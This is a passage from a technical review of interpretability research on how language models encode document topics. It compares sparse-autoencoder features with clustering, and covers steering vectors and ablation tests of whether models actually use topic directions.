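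The model also assumes that vectors are sums of contributions, so the derivation shows what an SAE estimates if the mixture picture is right, but it can't be evidence for that picture. (K-means has a similar justification, as a way to find the most probable groups when the clouds are round and equally wide.) The mathematics doesn't require the contributions to be topics, either. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that document vectors also encode sentiment, length and style.

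### Topics from SAE features

Girrbach and Akata also built a practical topic model, SAE-TM. They trained an SAE on document vectors from a text encoder, learned which words go with each feature, and then used k-means to merge the features into a chosen number of topics. Because k-means groups features rather than documents here, a document can still have many topics.

They compared it with eight neural topic models on five collections of news, reviews and tweets. A language model judged the topics in two ways. It rated how well each topic's top 20 words fit together, from 0 to 100, and it tried to spot an intruder among five words from the topic, where guessing succeeds 17 per cent of the time. Diversity is the average distance between the word lists of different topics. These are the results for SAE-TM and three of the strongest baselines:

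| Model | Intruder found (%), 50 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Diversity, 50 topics | Intruder found (%), 500 topics | Rating, 500 topics | Diversity, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TM | 54.3 | 77.3 | 3.67 | 40.5 | 71.2 | 3.57 |
| TSCTM | 44.6 | 69.8 | 3.87 | 21.7 | 17.7 | 3.70 |
| CombinedTM | 40.9 | 70.2 | 3.24 | 31.8 | 50.8 | 3.24 |
| AVITM | 38.7 | 69.1 | 3.36 | 31.1 | 59.6 | 3.13 |

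SAE-TM has the most coherent topics, and its advantage is especially large with 500 topics. Part of its lead over CombinedTM comes from the tweets, where CombinedTM scored no better than guessing. Without the tweets, the gap in finding intruders at 50 topics shrinks from 13 points to 7.

These scores don't help much in deciding whether topics are separate groups or mixtures, because they concern lists of words, and separate clusters could have equally coherent lists. Girrbach and Akata also left out BERTopic, the best-known method that clusters document vectors, because it gives each document at most one topic and so has a different aim. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the comparison without a clustering baseline.

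In another test, which is closer to the question, they picked one active topic per document and asked a language model whether it was relevant. The answer was yes 38 per cent of the time for SAE-TM and 29 per cent for the best baseline. So by this model's judgement, most of the topics that SAE-TM finds in a document don't seem relevant to it. Some may be too broad to recognise, and others may be small activations that improve the reconstruction without corresponding to any subject.

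### MonoTM

Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, tested mixtures against human labels. They trained SAEs on document vectors and fitted LDA with the SAE features in place of words and the activations in place of word counts. Earlier mechanistic topic models had done something similar with SAEs for a language model's hidden states. Joh and Yu then matched the resulting topics to the labels of three collections and computed F1, which is 1 for a perfect match:

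| Method | 20 Newsgroups | Web of Science | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA on SAE features | 0.677 | 0.575 | 0.319 |
| LDA on words | 0.367 | 0.515 | 0.345 |
| Best neural topic model | 0.577 | 0.551 | 0.254 |

The gain over word counts is large on newsgroup messages and modest on scientific abstracts. The SAE scores are probably slightly too high, because they average over twelve settings from the region that worked best.

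In 20 Newsgroups and Web of Science, each document has a single label, so the scoring rewards a method for putting each document in one group. Only the Reuters news stories can have several labels. On those, the SAE features did slightly worse than plain words, though they did slightly better (0.209 against 0.202) when rare labels counted as much as common ones. Joh and Yu also left out BERTopic because it doesn't estimate mixtures, so we don't know whether plain clusters would have matched the labels just as well.

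They also found that the features that are easiest to explain aren't the best for estimating mixtures. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and another predicted from the label which documents would activate it. On 20 Newsgroups, raising the number of active features per document from 8 to 32 cut the share of features that passed this check from 35 to 14 per cent, but raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.66. Using only the features that passed generally made the mixture estimates worse.

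Their full method, MonoTM, therefore estimates the mixtures from all features but describes the topics with only the validated ones. To check what the descriptions leave out, Joh and Yu looked at rejected features that were strongly associated with a topic. In Reuters, 71 per cent of these had labels about format, style or numbers, compared with about 5 per cent in the other two collections. Some of what defines a "topic" in the Reuters mixtures may be the way financial news is written. The same confusion of topic and genre affects clusters.

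### Do SAEs only cluster the data?

*SplInterp* (2025) treats k-means as an autoencoder that replaces each vector with the nearest centre, and shows that this is a special case of the kind of function an SAE computes. An SAE can divide the input space into many more regions, and its output can vary within each region, whereas k-means gives every vector in a region the same output. Because k-means is a special case, a good SAE reconstruction could mean only that the vectors form clusters.

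An informal experiment tested this on single-token hidden states from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. K-means explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, matching the number of features in the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) it was compared with. The SAEs often explained more than 90 per cent, but they used many active features per token, whereas k-means assigned each token to one cluster. Clustering after PCA did about as well as basic SAEs.

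The first version put clustering even closer to the SAEs, until two other researchers pointed out that it used a different definition of explained variance. One of them repeated the test on GPT-2 and found that 3,072 clusters explained about 87 per cent of the variance, while an SAE with 32 active features explained 95 per cent. Another commenter expected clustering to fall further behind in larger models, where a hidden state may belong to several groups at once. The experimenter concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

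Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction holds 82 per cent of the variance in layer 3 of Pythia-70M because a few tokens, especially the first, have extremely long vectors. Two clusters, one for these tokens and one for everything else, could therefore explain most of that 82 per cent without any information about content. In GPT-2, where the direction's share is 97 per cent, removing it from averaged hidden states left the accuracy of probes for sentiment, emotion and news topic unchanged at 80 per cent. Probes that used only that direction reached 38 per cent, not far above guessing.

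If the direction also accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in the clustering experiment, clusters that captured it fully and explained 87 per cent of the total would explain only 28 per cent of the remaining variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs, with 64 active features out of 2,048, explained 89 per cent of that remainder. But some clustering scores are below 82 per cent, so the direction probably had a smaller share in those tests, perhaps because they left out the extreme tokens. Repeating the comparison with the direction removed would settle this.

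The experimenter also ran k-means on random vectors and found that the clusters explained 70 to 85 per cent of the variance, but hadn't checked the code. If that result is right, high clustering scores aren't evidence of separate groups. It could be right only if the random vectors varied mostly in a few directions. For noise spread evenly over Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, 16,000 clusters can explain at most 4 per cent of the variance of new points.

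Even a fair difference in explained variance wouldn't show that topics are better described as mixtures, because an SAE uses a much longer description than clustering does. Identifying one cluster out of 16,000 takes 14 bits. Listing which 64 of 2,048 features are active takes about 400 bits, and recording how strong each one is takes more.

### Are clusters easier to interpret?

The blog post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* compares clusters and SAE features on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by how coherent their examples look. A language model was given 20 text snippets from one cluster and 20 from different clusters, and had to identify which set belonged together. It was right about 97 per cent of the time for clusters and 79 per cent for SAE features.

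According to the post, the samples were very unequal. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so its top 20 were extremely typical. Each SAE feature had about 39 candidates, so its top 20 included many weak examples. Snippets can also be coherent without separate groups, because any small region of a smooth continuum contains similar texts.

The clusters are only partly about topic. The post labels some of the 64 large ones as nouns, verbs, place names and biomedical text. The finest level has separate clusters for "in" after a verb, "in" at the start of a sentence and "in" in medical contexts. K-means assigns each token to one cluster, so that cluster has to combine word and topic. A mixture could describe the medical "in" with one direction for the word and another for medicine.

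### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine the two pictures. In their model, a hidden state belongs to one of many regions, and each region has its own few directions of variation:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, and $z$ is the position along them. *SplInterp* reaches the same combination from theory, because clustering plus a local PCA is the most accurate method of the type that includes SAEs and k-means.

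Shafran and colleagues fitted up to 32,000 regions, with 10 directions each, to single-token hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were broad, such as one for film genres, in which one direction led towards fantasy and another towards spy stories. Others were narrow, such as one for the token "National". With more regions, most of Gemma's regions became narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad. The model and the number of regions can therefore affect whether hidden states seem to group by theme or by word.

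Neighbouring regions often shared a theme. Of 670 regions, 61 per cent had the same theme as at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent had the same theme as all three. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger area for emotions. The regions look more like adjoining parts of a continuous space than isolated groups. Repeating the count with randomly chosen regions would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

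A further test shows that some information is in the choice of region and some is in the position within it. Shafran and colleagues replaced parts of Gemma's hidden states to change specific answers, using either the whole description or only the regions' centres. The centres alone worked as well as the whole description for facts such as a place's continent or language. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres reduced success from 80 to 39 per cent. The researchers didn't test topic.

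### Measurements that would decide it

The most direct test uses texts that combine two subjects, such as articles on medical law. A researcher could find the directions for medicine and law from single-subject texts, then ask people to estimate how much of each medical-law article concerns law. If topics are mixtures, the articles should lie close to the plane through the two directions, and those with more law should lie closer to the law direction. If medical law is a separate group, the articles should gather around one point regardless of their proportions, probably off the plane because of words like "malpractice".

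Joining a medical passage to a legal one wouldn't test this, because the average would lie between the two topics' centres whether topics are separate groups or mixtures. The articles should also be long, since a short text can lie between two topics only because the model still assigns probability to both.

Testing whether topics are separate groups or mixtures requires a fixed number of clusters or features. With enough clusters, a mixed topic such as medical law gets its own cluster, and with enough features it gets its own direction, so the two accounts can become hard to tell apart. With the number fixed, one can remove the dominant direction and compare how well clusters and SAEs reconstruct new texts when both descriptions have the same length in bits. This comparison should use averaged hidden states, since the clustering experiments described here used single tokens.

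Repeating each method from different random starts is also worthwhile. Delisle and Tan found that only 44 to 68 per cent of SAE features had a close match in another run on the same data, even after they removed the dominant direction. A topic direction that appears in one run but not the next is more likely an artifact of training in that run than a property of the hidden states. The same goes for clusters, and the adjusted Rand index would measure how well two runs agree.

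## Does the model use the topic information?

Clusters and probes show that hidden states contain information about topic, but not that the model uses it to predict the next word. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicts slightly better where its hidden states reflect the topic, but that is only a correlation. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden states while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

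Models sometimes hold information that they hardly use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes models trained on sequences of brackets. A probe could estimate how deeply the brackets were nested with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the direction the probe used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports a milder case, in which the hidden states of audio-language models contain more information about a speaker's intonation than the models' answers reflect.

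### A cluster centre as a steering vector

The simplest intervention starts from two averages. Average the hidden states over many texts on one topic, do the same for general text, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{\text{topic}} - \mu_{\text{general}}$$

In steering, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the model's hidden states at one layer while it generates text, so that $h_t$ becomes $h_t + \alpha v$. If the output moves towards the topic, the vector can influence what the model writes.

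When all texts have the same length, $\mu_{\text{topic}}$ is the centre of the topic's cluster and $\mu_{\text{general}}$ is the mean of the whole collection, so the steering vector points from the overall mean to the cluster centre. In the two-dimensional example, medical texts lie around (4, 0) and legal texts around (0, 4). If both are equally common, the overall mean is (2, 2) and the vector for medicine is (2, −2). Adding this vector twice to a typical legal text moves it to (4, 0), the centre of the medical cluster.

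The general text can include texts on the topic itself. If they make up a share $p$ of it, then

$$\mu_{\text{topic}} - \mu_{\text{general}} = (1-p)\,(\mu_{\text{topic}} - \mu_{\text{other}})$$

so the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) recommends comparing with the full dataset in this way when there are no matched counterexamples.

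A steering vector has the same problems as the clusters. If all the medical texts are drug leaflets, the vector reflects their layout as well as their subject. It also reflects differences in text length. If the first token has a vector of length 1,000, as in the earlier example, that token adds 10 units to the average of a 100-token medical text but only 5 to the average of a 200-token general text. The steering vector then includes the 5-unit difference, which is five times the length of the topic component.

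### Steering stories and summaries

The subtraction goes back to Jorgensen (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling the Activations of Language Models*, a master's thesis which found that the hidden states of all GPT-2 models are off-centre at every layer. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, developed this into a general method. They write each hidden state in a set of similar texts as

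$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + e_i$$

where $f$ is the property the texts share, $b$ is an offset present in all text and $e_i$ is noise. Averaging removes most of the noise, which leaves a multiple of $f$ plus $b$. The average over general text is roughly $b$, so subtracting it leaves the property. Centring makes no difference to k-means, but it matters here because the vector itself goes into the model.

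Jorgensen and colleagues listed the words that scored highest for each vector in GPT-2 XL to see what the vectors contained. With centring, the top words included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy stories, and "victorious" and "cheering" for sports stories. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all had the same five top words, including "enormous" and "unthinkable".

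They then gave GPT-2 Small the first half of a story and steered the continuation towards another genre. Compared with unsteered text, the continuations used more words typical of the target genre and fewer typical of the original story. The genres differ largely in subject. In an example from Llama 2 7B, a boy who has been kicking a football comes inside to report a strange creature in the garden, which turns out to be a fairy.

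Differences of means are still a widely used way to find steering vectors, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used them to change the focus of news summaries in 13 models. They used pairs of texts that differed mainly in topic, rather than general text. In Llama 3 1B, the average topic score was 0.14 with a neutral prompt and 0.16 when the prompt asked for the topic. Steering gave 0.16 at a strength of 1 and 0.25 at a strength of 2. Subtracting the vector twice lowered the score to 0.02.

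In larger models, prompts and steering worked about equally well. At steering strengths above 2, the summaries got much worse, with invented facts and then endless repetition of related words. The topic scores come from LDA, so repeated topic words could raise them without making the summary cover the topic any better.

Steering can also fail for properties that a probe detects well, as Agarwal found for qualities such as tone. Topic seems easier to steer, perhaps because a model can express it just by using certain words more often.

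### The effect of single dimensions

Roh and colleagues, whose t-SNE maps showed the clusters of MMLU subjects mentioned earlier, also looked for topic in individual dimensions, the single numbers that make up a hidden state. To find out which dimensions matter, they set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and tested the model on 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

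Within each subject, the 2,304 dimensions were ranked by how far accuracy fell. The largest drop averaged 14.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 56.5 per cent, and only the top 12 drops averaged 4 points or more. Because the drops were averaged by rank, the 12 dimensions can differ between subjects.

The drops are probably exaggerated. Each question counts for 2 points, and picking the worst of 2,304 dimensions on the same questions that provide the score also picks up bad luck. Roh and colleagues offer a fairer measure, because they also ranked dimensions by their average size on a separate set of questions. As a control, they masked dimensions of the same rank from another subject. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

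| Rank | Most damaging dimension | Largest dimension for the subject | Largest dimension for another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 11.4 | Not reported |
| 2 | 9.7 | 5.2 | Not reported |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

At ranks 5 and 10, the damage with a dimension chosen for the wrong subject is about half the damage with one chosen for the right subject. This difference is some evidence that these dimensions matter more for their own subject. One of them, dimension 2106, ranks seventh for biology and responds to words such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation".

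The control is missing for the two most important ranks, and the top-ranked dimension is unlikely to be specific to any subject. Dimension 334 ranks first in all four subjects that Roh and colleagues examined in detail. In the earlier biology prompt, its value at "biology" (147) is not far above its value at "questions" (about 118), and both are far below its value at the start token (2,048). This pattern looks much like the extreme values that appear at the first position whatever the text.

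Owen and colleagues tested what such values do in the base version of the same model. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.05 to 101.73, but setting them to their average left it at 8.05. The model therefore needs these values, but they can be constant. If dimension 334 holds such a constant, masking it damages the model in general, so a drop in biology scores isn't evidence that the model lost biology knowledge in particular. In Qwen3-8B, masking the most damaging dimension lowered accuracy from 73.3 to 22.0 per cent. That is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

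Dimensions with large values can also have a function unrelated to topic. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied dimensions whose last-layer values are extreme for most inputs. In Pythia 12B, setting 36 of these to zero lowered next-word accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent, while removing 36 random dimensions had almost no effect. When they kept only the 36 extreme dimensions, the model mostly predicted very common words such as "the" and "a". In Gemma 9B, removing the extreme dimensions had little effect.

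Setting each dimension to its average over all topics would be a better test than setting it to zero, because it removes only the variation around that average, including any information about topic, and keeps the constant part of the value.

Roh and colleagues also used their dimensions to steer the model, towards correct answers rather than a topic. Within each subject, they subtracted the average for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. Adding this vector raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and adding only its values in the largest dimensions raised it by 3.1. They got the larger gain by choosing the best number of dimensions separately for each subject. With the same number for every subject, the gain was between 1.5 and 2.1 points. Even the larger gain would show only that these dimensions affect how well the model answers, not that the model uses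 them to represent the subject.

### Topics built from SAE features

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Model Directions, Not Words*. They build topics from the features of an SAE for layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B, then steer the same model with those topics.

The first step is to count, for each feature, the tokens in a document where its activation is in the top fifth of its usual non-zero values. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to topic, such as purely grammatical ones. The counts then replace word counts in an existing topic model. In the LDA version, each topic $k$ is a distribution over features, with weight $\beta_{k,i}$ on feature $i$. Other versions are based on BERTopic, which clusters documents, and on ETM, a neural topic model.

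To compare feature-based models with word-based ones, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a document with topic descriptions from two models and asked which set fitted better. A feature-based model came first in 14 of 16 comparisons across eight collections. The advantage was largest for short comments, poems and stories, where it corresponds to a win rate of about 75 per cent against a word-based counterpart. Human judges mostly agreed with GPT-4.1's rankings. However, word-based models sometimes did better on standard measures of coherence, especially for ordinary articles.

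The results are also relevant to whether topics are mixtures. The LDA version beat the clustering version in 15 of the 16 comparisons. This could be partly because a mixture gives the judge several topics to consider for each document.

More than 70 per cent of the feature-based topics had a close counterpart among ordinary LDA topics on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills, but hardly any did on poems and short comments. The features describe tone and style as well as subject, so some of these new "topics" may not be topics in the sense used here.

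For steering, they add up the SAE's feature directions $w_i$, weighted by their importance in the topic, and scale the result to length 1:

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_i \beta_{k,i} w_i}{\lVert \sum_i \beta_{k,i} w_i \rVert}$$

They then replace a hidden state's component along $s_k$ with one of fixed size $\lambda$. A judge saw equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts and picked the one that best matched the topic. It chose a steered text 84 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

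Most of this success comes from strong steering, with strengths ($\lambda$) of 30 to 50 accounting for 80 per cent of the wins. When steered towards a sport topic, the model wrote about local customs at $\lambda = 10$, COVID-19 at 20, and basketball only from 30 upwards. Zheng and colleagues' description of the steered text as almost as fluent as normal holds only at low strengths. Perplexity, measured by the unsteered model, rose from 6.2 to between 7.5 and 8.9 at a strength of 30, and to between 11 and 20 at 50.

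### Could the vector work without being what the model uses?

Steering shows that a model responds to a vector, but not that it relies on that vector in normal use. For example, adding a vector near the last layer that directly raises the probability of "molecule" and "reaction" will make the output about chemistry, even if the model normally represents the topic in some other way.

One check is to add random vectors of the same size. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, did this for output language, probably the closest well-studied analogue to topic. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the direction that separates Chinese from English at layer 18 made 99.4 per cent of the characters Chinese, while a random vector of the same length made 2.7 per cent Chinese. So the effect comes from that specific direction rather than from disturbance in general.

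An artificial vector may produce hidden states the model never encounters, so another check uses naturally occurring ones. *Represented but Ignored* found that swapping in states from recordings with the opposite intonation also moved the answers in the expected direction. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that swapping the full state just before the output is almost certain to work, because that state has to contain whatever the later layers need.

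Neither check shows what the model relies on when nobody intervenes. To test that, researchers have to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour suffers. Srivastav found that adding and removing a direction can give different results. Adding the language direction could turn Qwen's Chinese output into English across a broad range of layers, but removing it at any one early or middle layer barely changed how much of the output was Chinese. Only removal at the final layer had a large effect, lowering the share of Chinese characters from 89 to 18 per cent.

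Later layers may restore information removed at one layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids this problem by removing a direction at all 80 layers of a model whose responses sometimes derail. The number of derailed responses out of 50 fell from 21 to 9 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing.

Zheng and colleagues come closest to running this test for topic. With $\lambda = 0$, their method removes the topic component without adding anything. On average, this made documents on the topic less likely relative to other documents. This suggests that the model uses the direction, because general damage should affect both groups. But documents on the topic have more of the component, so removing it changes their hidden states more. Making a random change of the same size to the same documents would show how much that matters.

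### An ablation for topic

A full test would start with topic directions from a crossed collection, so that they don't include genre or source. On new texts about the topic, the researcher would then replace every hidden state at every layer by

$$h - \big((h - \mu)\cdot \hat{v}\big)\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the topic direction scaled to length 1 and $\mu$ is the average over general text at that layer. This sets the topic component to its usual value instead of zero, so it keeps any constant the model depends on.

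The score should be the loss on the next word, broken down by kind of word. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) used this approach for information about position. Removing that information raised the loss by only 0.012 on average, but by 0.028 on numbers. Removing random directions raised the average loss by 0.001.

Removing the topic direction should raise the loss mainly on words typical of the subject. In the earlier example of medicine and law, the words "patient", "evidence" and "dose" raise the probability of medicine to 0.95, and the probability that "dose" comes next is then 0.00478. If removing the direction returned the model to even odds between the two subjects, the probability of "dose" would fall to 0.00275, and the loss on that word would rise by log(0.00478/0.00275) = 0.55. The loss on "the" wouldn't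 change if the word is equally common in both subjects. If one word in ten were like "dose" and the loss on the rest didn't change, the average loss would rise by only 0.055.

The best words to score are subject words that haven't yet appeared in the text, because the model can predict repeated words by copying. The same removal should do much less harm to predictions in texts on other topics, and random changes of equal size should do little harm in either case.

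The direction that best separates two clusters may miss much of what the model uses, which makes it hard to choose a direction to test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe for whether statements are true. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of the model's answers. Removing the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6.8 per cent, while removing 16 features chosen partly for their influence on the output flipped 12.1 per cent.

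If the ablation had no effect, the model might still use topic information. It could hold the same information in other directions or recompute it from the earlier words through attention. In the bracket experiment, the information seemed useless when researchers removed it from the residual stream, but further tests suggested that attention used it. Removing several topic directions at once would leave fewer of these alternatives, though the control would then have to remove the same number of random directions.
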